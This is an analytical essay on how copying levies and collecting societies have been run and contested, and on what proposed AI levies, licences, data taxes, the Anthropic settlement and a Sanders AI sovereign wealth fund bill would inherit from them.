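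Taxpayers pay as well. The Copyright Board of Canada spent $4.5 million on tariffs and licences in the year to March 2025, according to its *2024-2025* financial statements. Nearly all of that probably went on other tariffs, but if just 1% went on the CD levy, taxpayers would have paid about $45,000, equal to 12% of the levy's expected revenue in 2025.

Excess Copyright suspects that the CPCC keeps going only because it hopes a future government will extend the levy. That could be rational. The CPCC told Parliament that a $3 levy on phones and tablets would raise $40 million a year. If running the CPCC cost $200,000 a year, even a 1% annual chance of winning a single year of that revenue would be worth $400,000. But the musicians who give up their share today may not be the ones who benefit.

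### What a much larger AI fund would inherit

Fixed costs would not be the problem for a national AI tax that they were in Canada. If a scheme with a fixed cost of €200 million raised €45 billion, enough for €100 per EU resident, the fixed cost would take only 0.4% of the revenue. A cost of 5 cents per euro raised would matter far more, because it would take €2.25 billion. An existing tax office that charges a percentage of ordinary sales could probably keep this cost low, but a special agency that audits token counts and values each creator's contribution would find it much harder.

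Larger sums are not paid out any sooner. AI companies could dispute a large tax in court for years, and a cautious fund would hold back money in case it had to give refunds. A fund that raised €10 billion a year and held back 20% of each year's revenue for three years would have €6 billion in reserve. At 3% interest, the reserve would earn €180 million a year, so the law should specify who receives the interest.

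Unmatched money would be a serious problem for a data dividend, because many people whose writing trained a model wrote under a pseudonym or have died. If the fund asked people to claim, as Norma does, it would not have to search for them, but few would fill in a form and prove authorship for $10. A flat dividend would have fewer missing recipients.

Legislators would also need to decide in advance where unclaimed money goes. The directive leaves this largely to a society's members, so people the society never found take no part in the decision. If the members can add the unclaimed money to their own payments, they have little reason to pay for a longer search.

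## Have the organisations in the middle captured the money?

Critics who accuse a collecting society of capturing a levy can mean different things. They may mean that insiders take money that belongs to others or, more subtly, that insiders write the rules for dividing the money so that they or their groups receive more than the scheme's purpose justifies. They may also mean that, because the levy pays its staff, the society campaigns for it even when it no longer does much good.

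Each accusation needs its own evidence. Proving theft requires evidence of a payment that nobody had authority to make or that bought nothing real, and preferably a court judgment. Payments under a slanted rule may all be lawful, so the accuser has to show who adopted the rule, what they gained, and whether anything, such as harm they had suffered, could justify the gain. Self-preservation is even harder to prove, because a society that depends on a levy for its income will defend it even when the levy is good. The best evidence would be that the society ignored or hid signs that its levy had stopped working.

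### The investigation of SGAE

On 1 July 2011 Spain's Civil Guard raided the Madrid headquarters of SGAE, the society whose claim against Padawan had led to the EU court's 2010 ruling on harm. Wolters Kluwer's *SGAE-gate. Spanish Collecting Society Facing Corruption*, written soon after the raid, reports investigators' allegations that SGAE's digital unit had paid €26.4 million between 2003 and 2009 to private firms linked to SGAE executives. The investigators doubted that the firms' services, which included software for protecting copyright online and a website for Spanish-language culture, were worth that much.

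The National High Court acquitted SGAE's former president and nine other defendants, according to Vidal in *Auren secures acquittal for part of the defendants*. Prosecutors had sought prison terms of between two and twelve and a half years. The judges found no proof that the defendants had acted outside SGAE's governing bodies, and concluded that they had carried out those bodies' decisions. SGAE had already withdrawn its own criminal and civil claims because it did not consider itself harmed.

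The case also had less to do with the levy than its origins suggest. Associations of restaurants, internet firms and computer businesses made the original complaint in 2007, and they saw themselves as victims of the levy. But the charges concerned what SGAE bought, and would have been the same if all the money had come from concert licences.

The court's reasoning limits what criminal law can do for a society's members. If the board approves a contract and the managers carry it out, a member who thinks the price is too high has to persuade the board or win a vote. IMAIE, the Italian society that the authorities dissolved in 2009, failed to distribute performers' money, so it is not an example of theft either.

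### Royalties for music in the middle of the night

A later dispute at SGAE is better evidence of slanted rules. Broadcasters pay SGAE for the music they use, and SGAE divides the money among the rights holders. Music Ally's *Spanish collecting society SGAE rejoins Cisac after reforms* (2021) describes a scheme known as "The Wheel", in which some television channels played certain members' music through the night. Those members received a large part of the broadcasting money, although probably few people were watching.

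According to Legrand's *CISAC votes the temporary expulsion of Spain's SGAE* (2019), the beneficiaries included some SGAE executives and a handful of local music publishers. International publishers such as peermusic and Warner/Chappell complained that SGAE had excluded them from its board. Either fact alone might have an innocent explanation, but together they are what one would expect from a slanted rule, because some of those who gained had influence over SGAE and some of those who lost had no board seat from which to object.

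CISAC expelled SGAE in May 2019 and readmitted it in March 2021. The reforms that CISAC (2021) lists include a 20% cap on night-time music's share of royalties. Suppose a channel pays €1 million in music fees and half the music it plays is at night. Dividing the money by minutes would give night-time music €500,000, while the cap allows €200,000. If only 5% of the audience watches at night, dividing the money by audience would give night-time music €50,000. In this example, the cap removes most of the distortion, but night-time music still receives four times as much as it would if the money were divided by audience.

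This was also broadcasting money. But a levy can have the same weakness if it is distributed according to broadcasts, as half of the Canadian performers' money is. Anyone who can get a station to play a song at four in the morning can then also collect levy money for home copies that nobody made.

### Authors against their publishers

The clearest dispute over how to divide levy money was between authors and their publishers. It reached the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) through a case involving a printer company. *Hewlett-Packard v Reprobel* (2015) recounts that in August 2004 the Belgian society Reprobel asked HP for €49.20 for each combined printer and copier it sold. Belgian law split the money equally between authors and publishers, so each group would have received €24.60 before running costs. HP went to court in 2010. In 2012 a Brussels court found that both the charge on the machines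 and the equal split broke EU law, and both sides appealed.

On the division, *The Reference to the CJEU in Case C-572/13* (European Copyright Society, 2015) framed the question as whether a country may give publishers a share directly when EU law does not list them among the original holders of the right to control copying. In November 2015 the EU court held that Belgium's law was unlawful. The court reasoned that fair compensation makes up for harm to people who hold the copying right, which the 2001 directive gives to authors, performers, record producers, film producers and broadcasters. Publishers are not on that list, so in law the exception does them no harm, and they cannot take money that would otherwise go to authors. The system the court ruled on did not require publishers to ensure that authors benefited, even indirectly, from the publishers' half.

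The publishers had a reasonable economic case. Suppose a book sells for €20, of which the author receives €2 and the publisher keeps €4 after paying the printer, the shop and the author. If someone copies the book instead of buying it, the publisher loses twice as much as the author. A record company in the same position can claim from the levy because the directive lists record producers. It doesn't list book publishers, and it is hard to find an economic reason for leaving them out.

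A publisher's rights in a book come from its contract with the author, so the two can bargain over who should receive what. If publishers lose their levy income, they can offer lower royalties on new books, and most authors have little power to resist. Publishers can't make that adjustment for books already under contract, so the legal division of the money probably matters most for older books.

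IP-Watch's *Publishers Not Entitled To Compensation Under Reprography Exception, EU High Court Rules* (2015) reports that Reprobel thought countries could still create a separate payment for publishers. This would not reduce what authors receive, but someone would have to pay more. EMMA, which represents magazine publishers, wanted the EU to change the directive instead.

### Martin Vogel and VG Wort

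In Germany, VG Wort collects levy money for writers and publishers, and as a rule it paid publishers up to half. Martin Vogel, an academic author, sued it over the practice. VG Wort's statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, dates the suit to the end of 2011, while one from the authors' side dates Vogel's first suit to 2009. According to a Bundestag paper, two Munich courts ruled against VG Wort, in 2012 and 2013, and called its division of the money arbitrary. The Federal Court of Justice largely agreed in April 2016.

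A slanted rule can survive for a long time when each person loses only a little. A scholar who received €300 a year and should have had €600 would have gained little from fighting through three courts. The authors' statement to parliament says that the judgment ended decades of unlawful payments. VG Wort was probably not the only society with this practice. Verweyen (2016), a lawyer's statement to parliament, says that GEMA and the societies for visual art and sheet music also had unlawful distribution plans.

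After the judgment, VG Wort had to reclaim several years of payments, totalling tens of millions of euros, from publishers and pass the money on to authors. Large publishers could probably absorb the loss, but small ones had spent the money years earlier on books that might not have made a profit.

On the day of the judgment, Flisek and Ehrmann (2016), in *Vogel-Verfahren*, called for a law that would let publishers share in the money. They spoke for the Social Democrats in parliament, who were part of the governing coalition. Parliament had already amended the copyright act, with effect from 2008, to preserve the publishers' share, but the courts had found the amendment insufficient. A new German law could not override the EU directive, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2016), parliament's research service, explained that autumn.

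Parliament therefore began by allowing authors, from December 2016, to share the money with a publisher if they agreed to do so after publication. This timing kept publishers from making consent a condition of accepting a book. In 2019 a new EU copyright directive removed the larger obstacle by allowing countries to treat an author's transfer or licence of rights as a sufficient basis for the publisher to claim a share. Germany used this option in 2021, and authors now receive at least two thirds as a rule.

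Publishers thus regained much of what they had lost, this time through legislation. Under the arrangement that the courts struck down, a society that had publishers among its members paid them a flat share of money that the law assigned to authors. Under the present rules, the legislature has granted publishers a share and set a minimum that authors should normally receive. Publishers lobbied for the change, which may be why they got it. But a group that publicly asks parliament for money has to give reasons, and authors can object before they lose anything.

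There was also a practical argument for including publishers. A Bundestag committee paper warned that the judgments had called joint societies of authors and publishers into question. A joint society has only one office to pay for and can negotiate for both sides. If publishers had left, authors might have kept a larger share of a smaller sum. The argument is plausible, but it also suited the societies to make it, and nobody ran authors-only societies for long enough to compare their costs and revenue.

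### Money for culture, or for friends?

A collecting society can also reduce individual payments by spending on things that are supposed to benefit its members collectively. France sets aside a quarter of its levy money for culture, and Austria's law assigns half to social and cultural institutions. CISAC counts more than 20 countries with specific laws of this kind. The money pays for artists' pensions, educational programmes, music festivals and films, among other things.

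Amazon challenged the Austrian arrangement when austro mechana sued it over blank media. It argued that the levy was not fair compensation if half of it never reached the people it was meant to compensate, and that it therefore did not have to pay. In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), the EU court disagreed. It held that compensation can be indirect, through social and cultural institutions set up for rightsholders, provided that those institutions actually benefit rightsholders and operate without discrimination.

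The conditions can be hard to meet. A pension fund for musicians clearly benefits rightsholders. A school workshop, which France's categories also allow, mainly benefits the pupils, although it employs an artist for a day and may create future audiences. It is also hard to ensure that foreign rightsholders benefit. If Austrian households copy a British songwriter's work and the levy collected for it comes to €100, €50 goes to institutions in Vienna. She may be formally eligible for a grant but is unlikely to know it exists.

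The case for these deductions is strongest when individual payments are tiny. In France, the quarter deducted for culture comes to roughly €62 million a year. Dividing it among all rightsholders would add a third to everyone's payment, or €9 for someone who now receives €27. The same money can keep hundreds of festivals going or pay for first recordings by musicians whom few people have copied yet. On this view, rightsholders would hardly notice the extra payment, but both they and the public value what the deduction funds.

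The opposing view is that funding grants from the levy gives societies a budget for patronage. The person whose work was copied has a claim on the money, but a grant committee chooses who receives it, and a festival that depends on the grant has an incentive to praise the levy when politicians discuss cutting it. French regulations have counted action to defend and promote creators' interests as aid to creation, so the levy people pay when they buy a phone can help pay for campaigns to keep it.

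EDRi accepts that artists should be paid but says that the levy has discredited copyright law among citizens. Spending levy money on culture could make this worse or better. Buyers who resent compensating a pop star for copies they never made might be happier to support a local theatre, or might ask why a charge on phones is paying for theatres at all. If the purpose is to support the arts, it is more honest to fund them from an arts budget that parliament votes on each year. The societies prefer the levy because an arts budget is easier to cut.

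France has tried to limit favouritism. A society's members vote on how to spend the money, normally by a two-thirds majority, and the society may not give it all to one organisation. A public database names the recipients and the amounts, and a commission attached to the national audit court examines the societies' accounts. An investigator could use the database to test the charge of patronage, by comparing how often projects connected to board members win grants with how often similar outside projects do. High totals for well-known festivals would be weak evidence of patronage, because a sensible committee might choose them anyway.

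### Members, inspectors and rivals

Since 2014, EU law has relied on members to control their collecting societies. A general meeting decides the distribution policy and the rules on deductions, a supervisory body monitors the managers, and the society publishes a yearly transparency report. However, a society may link voting rights to how long members have belonged and how much money they have received. Members who gain from a slanted distribution rule can then also gain votes to help keep it.

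SGAE's members approved new statutes only in early 2020, months after the expulsion and after earlier attempts had failed (Legrand, 2020, *SGAE members approve new statutes while international publishers and CMOs seek alternative*). Three years passed between the international publishers' complaint to CISAC in March 2018 and SGAE's readmission. This sequence suggests that outside pressure did more to bring about reform than the members' votes, or at least that the votes would have taken longer without it.

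State supervision had been weak in Spain. According to a record of the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of parliament, a Constitutional Court ruling removed the culture ministry's powers over collecting societies. The ministry could no longer demand information, order inspections and audits, or send a representative to board meetings. The court had ruled on which level of government held these powers, not on how much scrutiny the societies needed. By 2018 the ministry could again issue a formal warning to SGAE, and it closed that warning in 2021, according to SGAE's *Resumen anual*.

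SGAE shows some signs of improvement. CISAC's *SGAE distributed 360 million euros among over 97,000 members in 2025* reports that SGAE's administration fees fell to 16.57% and that the number of people it paid rose by 16.5% in a year, while the total paid rose by 3.1%. The average payment therefore fell from about €4,200 to €3,700. This is consistent with money being spread more widely, as one would hope after the end of a scheme that favoured a few. But the figures come from SGAE and its confederation, and an average cannot show whether the largest payments shrank. Annual figures for the amount received by the top 1% of members would be much better evidence.

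Competition could also discipline a society if authors were free to take their rights elsewhere. Rival societies complained that SGAE required its members to hand over all their rights, which led to an investigation in 2017. SGAE escaped a penalty in a lower court, but the Supreme Court annulled that judgment in the autumn of 2026 (Santos, 2026, *El Supremo anula la sentencia que dejó sin sanción a la SGAE*). The Spanish competition authority separately fined SGAE €6.4 million over the prices it charged broadcasters (CNMC, 2024). All radio stations and most television channels had ended up paying close to a flat fee however much of SGAE's music they used, so they had little reason to deal with its rivals.

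Neither case is about levy money, and competition would help less with a levy because most countries have a single collector that importers must pay. Fines can also fall on the members they are meant to protect. SGAE is a non-profit organisation, so if it paid the €6.4 million out of royalties, its members would bear the cost. That would be about €66 for each person it paid in 2025, including those who had no say over the prices.

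Published accounts are cheaper and may be more useful. Outsiders can see from the Dutch supervisor's reports how long Thuiskopie holds money and why, but they can't find this out about the Canadian collector. Accounts don't stop a board from adopting a bad rule, but people who lose out can use them as evidence at a members' meeting or in court.

### Defending the income

Collecting societies defend levies, perhaps further than the evidence supports. CISAC's study calls the objection that levies hurt consumers largely unfounded, because each household pays so little. That is a fair reply to the complaint that levies are expensive, but it does not address the objection that home copying may now do very little harm, in which case even a small charge would be too much. The study also treats flat revenue as a reason to extend levies to more devices, though a drop in copying could equally be a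 reason to let some of that revenue fall.

This looks like advocacy, but it doesn't prove that CISAC knows levies have outlived their purpose. The device makers aren't neutral either. Nokia paid for research that cast doubt on the harm from copying, and the businesses whose complaint started the SGAE investigation wanted to stop paying. Because each side has an interest in one half of the evidence, studies that neither side funded, such as Kretschmer's, deserve more weight than their small number suggests.

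Self-interest can also encourage good conduct. SGAE was a founding member of CISAC and one of its most important, so expelling it was a loss to CISAC. According to Legrand, CISAC's director general explained the decision partly by the need to protect the image of collective management. An organisation that depends on public tolerance has a reason to deal with scandals, particularly those visible abroad.

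### The same risks in an AI fund

Anyone who could influence the contracts of a large AI fund would stand to gain more than they could from a copying levy. If the fund held €100 billion and paid outside managers 0.5% a year, the fees would be €500 million, almost half of what all the world's copying levies raise. A board could legally approve generous fees, and the SGAE judgment suggests that criminal law would do little to help afterwards. Open bidding and publishing each contract would help more, because critics could compare the price with other funds' fees before the fund paid anything.

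The payout rules would matter most in a fund for people whose work trained AI models. Publishers, record companies and large websites would have lawyers and lists of what they own, while most individual writers would not know that the drafting had begun. VG Wort's history suggests that the law should set the split between companies and individuals, with a minimum for individuals, before there is money to fight over. Board seats for small claimants would help only if their votes didn't depend on how much the fund already paid them. An equal payment to every resident would leave a board much less to decide.

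A collecting society defends the levy against the companies that pay it. People who received dividends from an AI fund would have an interest in preserving the fund, and if it owned shares in AI companies, they would also gain when those companies did. If a safety rule would cut the companies' profits by a fifth and a resident's dividend from €500 to €400, millions of people would have a small reason to oppose it, and the companies would certainly remind them. This effect would be weaker if the fund held shares across the whole economy or was financed by a tax on AI sales, though a sales tax would still tie the dividend to how much AI people bought.

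An agency funded by a compute tax would be closer to a levy collector. It would have reason to defend the tax even after computing power became a poor measure of AI's gains. Legislators could make the tax expire unless they renewed it, and fund the review from the general budget so that the reviewers' jobs did not depend on the outcome. A renewal requirement alone may not be enough, since Canada's Copyright Board keeps renewing the levy on CDs largely on the collector's own evidence.

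## What would a levy on AI for the benefit of creators inherit?

Some copyright scholars and officials want to charge AI companies a levy and spend the money on authors, artists and musicians. In most versions, creators would get a payment in place of the right to refuse the use of their work, as German composers did in 1965.

Legal scholars suggested something similar for file sharing in the early 2000s. In 2003, Neil Netanel proposed a levy on products and services that file sharing made more valuable, such as internet access and music players. William Fisher's *Promises to Keep* (2004) described a tax on devices and internet access. The government would distribute the revenue according to how often people used each registered work. In return, people could have shared music and films freely.

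Neither plan became law. French deputies voted in December 2005 to legalise file sharing for a fee, but the government had the vote reversed within months. Record companies and film studios didn't want to give up control over prices, and critics objected that people who never shared files would pay for those who did. Meanwhile, licensed services such as iTunes, and later Spotify, gave people a legal alternative. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, credits these services with reducing piracy after lawsuits and stricter laws had achieved little.

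A licensing market that depends on rightsholders' agreement would probably pay big publishers and leave most individuals with nothing. Opponents of an AI levy can draw the lesson that legislators should wait for such a market, and by September 2025 AI developers had signed deals worth at least $300 million with publishers and other content owners. But a streaming service can license most popular music from a few large companies, while a language model learns from text by hundreds of millions of people. Peukert cites research on a large image dataset in which about 0.07% of rightsholders had actively agreed to the use of their work and 2% had refused it. The rest had done neither.

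### Charging for output or for training

Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, proposed a levy on AI output in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023). Companies whose systems produce literary and artistic work would pay a lump sum to collecting societies, whose social and cultural funds would spend it on human creators. AI output can compete with human work whatever the model was trained on, so the levy doesn't require proof of which books a company used. It would also apply equally to models trained in California and in Paris, whereas a charge on training would encourage developers to train where no charge applies.

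This design needs no distribution key, because nobody receives money for a particular work. But it shares the weakness of the French and Austrian cultural funds, where committees choose the recipients. A novelist who never applies for a grant would get nothing, however much a model had learned from her books.

The base is also hard to define, since the same model writes poems and invoices. Suppose a company sells €1 billion of AI services in the EU and the levy is 5%. It would owe €50 million if the levy covered everything, but €5 million if the levy covered only literary and artistic output and a tenth of the company's output counted. A survey would probably estimate that share well enough, as surveys do for copying on phones, although phone makers have contested those surveys for decades and AI companies would have more money at stake. No country appears to have enacted an output levy.

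In December 2025 a committee of India's industry department proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on any work they had accessed lawfully, in return for royalties set under the law (Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*). Copyright owners would not be able to opt out. A new non-profit body would collect the royalties for both members and non-members (LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining*, 2025). The committee argued that letting developers train without paying would leave creators, especially small ones, with little control or compensation (BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*).

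A single collector would spare AI developers from negotiating with millions of copyright owners, but it would have the same trouble as copying levies in finding the people who are owed money and deciding how much to send abroad.

According to LexisNexis, the body would ask for payment only once a company had commercialised its model. This would help start-ups and university researchers. But if one company released a model for free and another made money from it, neither might have to pay, unless the law charged whichever company earned the revenue.

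Scaria (2026), in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*, asks whether such a payment is really compensation. The question matters legally as well as politically, since a court struck down Australia's levy on blank tapes over it. A royalty based on AI sales would be easier to calculate than one based on the harm from training, but it would look more like a tax.

The Indian plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper, on copyright in works that AI produces, by February 2026, and the government was likely to amend the copyright act after that. The paper still hadn't appeared in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI, the Delhi High Court gave India's first decision on whether training a language model on copyrighted material is infringement.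 *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the decision a narrow escape for OpenAI. If Indian courts end up allowing training without permission, AI companies will lose their main reason to welcome a compulsory licence, which is protection from lawsuits.

Two studies for the European Parliament in 2025 recommended that the law allow AI training and require payment. The Parliament itself preferred voluntary licensing. Anne Bergman-Tahon, the long-time director of the Federation of European Publishers, wrote in a comment under Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework* that 460 of 610 members had voted in March 2026 for a report favoring it. The vote doesn't bind the European Commission, which would have to propose any new law.

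### How the Parliament study compares the options

Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, built a model to compare a statutory licence with voluntary licensing and with free exceptions. In the model, the value of AI depends on the works it can learn from:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

A is the most that any user would pay for AI, D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of that stock that developers may use. Freshness, μ, is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace outdated ones, capped at 1. The exponents γ and m determine how much A falls when works are missing or stale, respectively. Peukert sets γ at 2.88, so removing 2% of works lowers A by nearly 6%. With m at 0.5, a 21% shortfall in new works lowers A by about 11%.

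After Unsplash, a website of free photographs, released pictures for commercial AI research, photographers whose work was in the release cut their uploads by 21% compared with others.

A royalty is supposed to reverse this decline. If AI companies pay a share r of their sales S, and administration takes a share τ of that payment, creators receive (1 − τ) × r × S. Peukert sets τ at 10%, roughly the average for the 19 of 163 European collecting societies whose figures he could obtain. The best royalty for society is the lowest one that returns the flow of new works to the replacement level, because anything higher only raises prices and running costs.

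The model is fitted to American data, and the results are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Statutory licence | Voluntary licensing, equal bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to users | 96.7 | 54.9 |
| Income of AI companies | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Gain to creators, after the cost of new works | about 0 | 32.2 |
| Administration | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| Total | 98.8 | 84.6 |

A free exception comes to $79.8 billion. Letting owners opt out lowers that to $73.9 billion, because it removes some works without paying for new ones.

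The statutory licence has the highest total in the table but leaves creators about $32 billion worse off than voluntary licensing would, so publishers could accept every number and still oppose it. Peukert answers that copyright exists to encourage new works, and paying more for existing works doesn't produce new ones. The extra money creators would get from voluntary licensing would come mostly from users.

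In 2001, a US appeals court refused to give the file-sharing service Napster a compulsory licence. The court worried that Napster would escape penalties and that copyright owners would lose the right to refuse use of their works. Peukert replies that a licence could cover only future works, so owners could still sue over past use. On the right to refuse, he argues that owners who withdraw their works ignore the harm to everyone who uses the AI model.

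### What the result depends on

Peukert recommends a "modest" royalty, but in this simulation it takes about half of AI sales. Administration costs of $243 million, at 10% of royalties, imply royalties of about $2.4 billion, while AI companies keep $2.3 billion. The price of AI roughly doubles, yet use falls by only about 1%, because Peukert assumes that users value AI at more than forty times what they pay for it. If sales were ten times as high, the same $2.4 billion would be about 5% of them.

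The cost of new works is a weaker part of the calculation. Peukert bases it on an estimate that a song cost $1.14 to produce in 2011, or $1.64 in 2025 money, which few musicians would find realistic. He then applies this to a stock of works measured on the same scale as users' willingness to pay, not to a count of actual songs or books, so the resulting $2.2 billion is not really an estimate of what creators need. But the ranking depends on this figure, because the licence's $19 billion lead over a free exception would disappear if the missing works cost about ten times as much to replace.

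The royalty also covers only works that creators would not otherwise have made, and no collecting society could identify them. If a society paid the same royalty for every new work, the bill would rise from $2.2 billion to about $10 billion, and about four fifths of the money would go to works that people would have made anyway. A society that paid by sales or radio play, as levy collectors often do, would also pay for old hits.

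It is also unclear whether payment would bring the missing works back. Unsplash's photographers were giving their pictures away, so some may have stopped because they disliked AI companies using their work. Peukert concedes that the research on photo sites can't show whether money was the reason. He cites evidence that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it. That effect is plausible when the payment is large enough to replace part of a day job, but copying levies have rarely paid that much.

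By contrast, the administrative costs that levy critics complain about hardly matter here. Doubling them to 20% would add only about $0.3 billion. Peukert advises regulators to set the royalty slightly too high if they are unsure, since a small excess does little damage while a shortfall immediately reduces the supply of new works. Collecting societies would no doubt cite this advice in tariff disputes.

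Peukert describes the numbers as illustrations, not policy advice, and has published an online version of the model in which anyone can change the assumptions. The model offers reasonable support for the claim that a compulsory licence can avoid a great deal of bargaining, but much less support for any particular rate.

### A tax that companies could avoid by explaining their data

The computer scientist Nick Vincent (2026) proposed a different charge in June, partly in response to the Sanders plan for public ownership of AI shares. Vincent presumes that a highly capable model owes much of its value to data that people created collectively, such as Wikipedia, open-source code, public posts and the traces they leave on websites. A company that makes money from such a model would pay tax on part of its "rents", roughly its profits beyond a normal return. It could reduce the tax by showing that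 the model's abilities came from data it had licensed or otherwise acquired fairly.

In Vincent's example, a company earns $10 billion in rents and the law presumes that half comes from collective data, so $5 billion is taxable. If the company shows that half of the data that mattered came from acceptable sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion.

To show this, the company would first list its data, how it acquired each part, and how much it used each part in training. It would then run experiments, such as training models without some of the data to see which abilities got worse. Independent auditors would assess the evidence under rules set by the tax authority, and the company would have to provide more evidence for more capable models.

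The proceeds would go to national funds or, ideally, an international one. Vincent advises against paying people according to the value of their data, so nobody would have to calculate what a novel or a forum post was worth. A fund that spent the money on public goods would avoid the small claims that Curry and Evelyn pursued in the United States, but it would not pay authors for their own books.

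The presumption resembles the EU rule for office computers, which lets a country presume they are used for private copying if business buyers can get an exemption. An office only has to declare what it uses its computers for, but an AI company would have to answer a research question about where its model's abilities come from. Experts may disagree on the answer, because computing power, better algorithms and the tools around a model also contribute. Large companies could afford the experiments, while smaller ones might pay the full tax because they couldn't. Vincent wants special treatment for small, open and non-profit projects, which would help some of them but add disputes over which projects qualify.

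The tax could also shift money towards large rightsholders. If the rate were 20%, evidence that cut the taxable amount by $2.5 billion would save the company $500 million, so it would be willing to pay up to that much for licences. A publisher with a well-documented catalogue could easily sell a licence, but someone who had answered questions on a forum for ten years could not. Vincent would regard a healthy data market as a success, and hopes that data unions and trusts would bargain on behalf of individuals. Until such bodies exist on a large scale, much of the money that leaves the public fund would probably go to companies that already own a lot of content.

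Vincent anticipates several ways companies might cheat. A company might train on text written by another model and describe it as its own, so he wants such text to carry the same obligations as the data used to train that model. He also wants auditors to check licences between related companies for artificial prices. He acknowledges that the plan would fail if the companies captured the auditors. The plan is so far a blog post, in which Vincent asks readers whether it is "too crazy".

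### How the Anthropic settlement paid authors

Authors have already received money from one AI company, Anthropic, through a lawsuit. In 2024 three writers sued it over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which requires no permission or payment, but that pirating books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, more than all the world's copying levies raise in a year.

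The settlement covers only Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the books up to August 2025, and leaves authors free to sue over what its models produce. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that Anthropic says it used neither pirate collection to train any of its commercially released language models. Although the settlement is not a levy or a licence for training, the lawyers had to find hundreds of thousands of rightsholders and divide a fixed sum among them, as a collecting society does.

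The *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement paid the same amount for every eligible book, which avoided any argument about sales or how much a model had learned from each title. Claims covered 440,490 of the 482,460 books, or 91.3% (Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*), compared with a usual rate of around 10% in class actions. Only 54% of the books had claims in the figures that lawyers filed eleven days before the deadline (Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026)). A payment of about $3,000 gives people a good reason to file a claim, and the administrator wrote to nearly 595,000 potential claimants.

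The first payments went out in the week of 23 November 2026, more than a year after the settlement. Each book with no dispute was due $2,203.56, about 70% of its full payment. The rest was to follow Anthropic's stock market listing that month. If the full payment comes to about $3,150, claimants will receive roughly 92% of the fund.

The lawyers had asked for 12.5%, or $187.5 million. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who approved the settlement on 20 July, awarded them about $101.56 million, or 6.8%, and held back a tenth of that until they account for the distribution. Dutch levies lose between a tenth and a fifth to running costs, so the settlement compares well. But it is a single large payment from one company, whereas a levy collector has to find importers and pay staff every year. A judge also reviewed the fees before the lawyers received them, and few members of collecting societies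 can arrange a similar review.

Dividing each book's payment has been harder. By default, the author and publisher of a trade or university press book each get half. Authors who own all the rights, such as self-published authors, keep everything. Educational books have no default split. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) reports that many educational publishers want 90% where the contract gives the author a 10% royalty. Some publishers claimed 100% by mistake, and some agents claimed 15% although they own no rights. The administrator pays the disputing parties nothing until they agree or a court-appointed official decides.

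A statutory licence would have the same problem unless the law fixed the split, as Germany's now does for its levies. A fixed split is quicker, but it can override a contract that gave the author more.

The settlement also excluded many books, since it covered only those with a standard identification number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Anthropic had collected more than seven million pirated books, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026), so the eligible titles came to less than 7% of that total, which may include duplicates. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reprints a complaint from an author whose publisher had failed to register three of her books. She lost about $4,500 on those, while the publisher was due $3,000 for two others that it had registered. One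 publisher, Macmillan, has offered to compensate authors for books it failed to register.

Paying the same for every book worked partly because the list of eligible books was closed. Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, so nobody could write one in 2026 to get a share. An annual levy that paid for new works, as Peukert recommends, would lack that protection. At $3,000 a title, someone who used AI to write a thousand short books could claim $3 million, unless the collecting body could prove that no human had written them.

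## Would an equal dividend from a public fund avoid these disputes?

An equal dividend needs no distribution key and no proof of contribution, so it would avoid the arguments over shares that have occupied collecting societies for decades. Someone would still have to decide which companies pay, who is eligible and who controls the fund. Alaska has paid eligible residents nearly equal dividends since 1982, and its residents now argue mostly about how much to pay out in total.

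### How the Sanders bill would work

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax that AI companies pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half of the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as large a stake as before.

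The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust the computing threshold every year as training became more efficient, so it should go out of date more slowly than Canada's list of recording media. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and only that part would owe the tax.

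The plan would cover far more companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the ones people usually mention when discussing it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among those it would reach.

The shares would go into a fund run by seven commissioners, whom the president would nominate and the Senate confirm. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs. It could spend the money on direct payments to the public, but also on health care, education, housing and the environment.

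As of August 2026, the bill had one sponsor and had not advanced since the day Sanders introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee (BillTrack50, 2026). *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Sanders did not expect the bill to pass. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Would it pay $1,000 a person?

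*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that a 5% payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million residents if Congress spends none of it on anything else.

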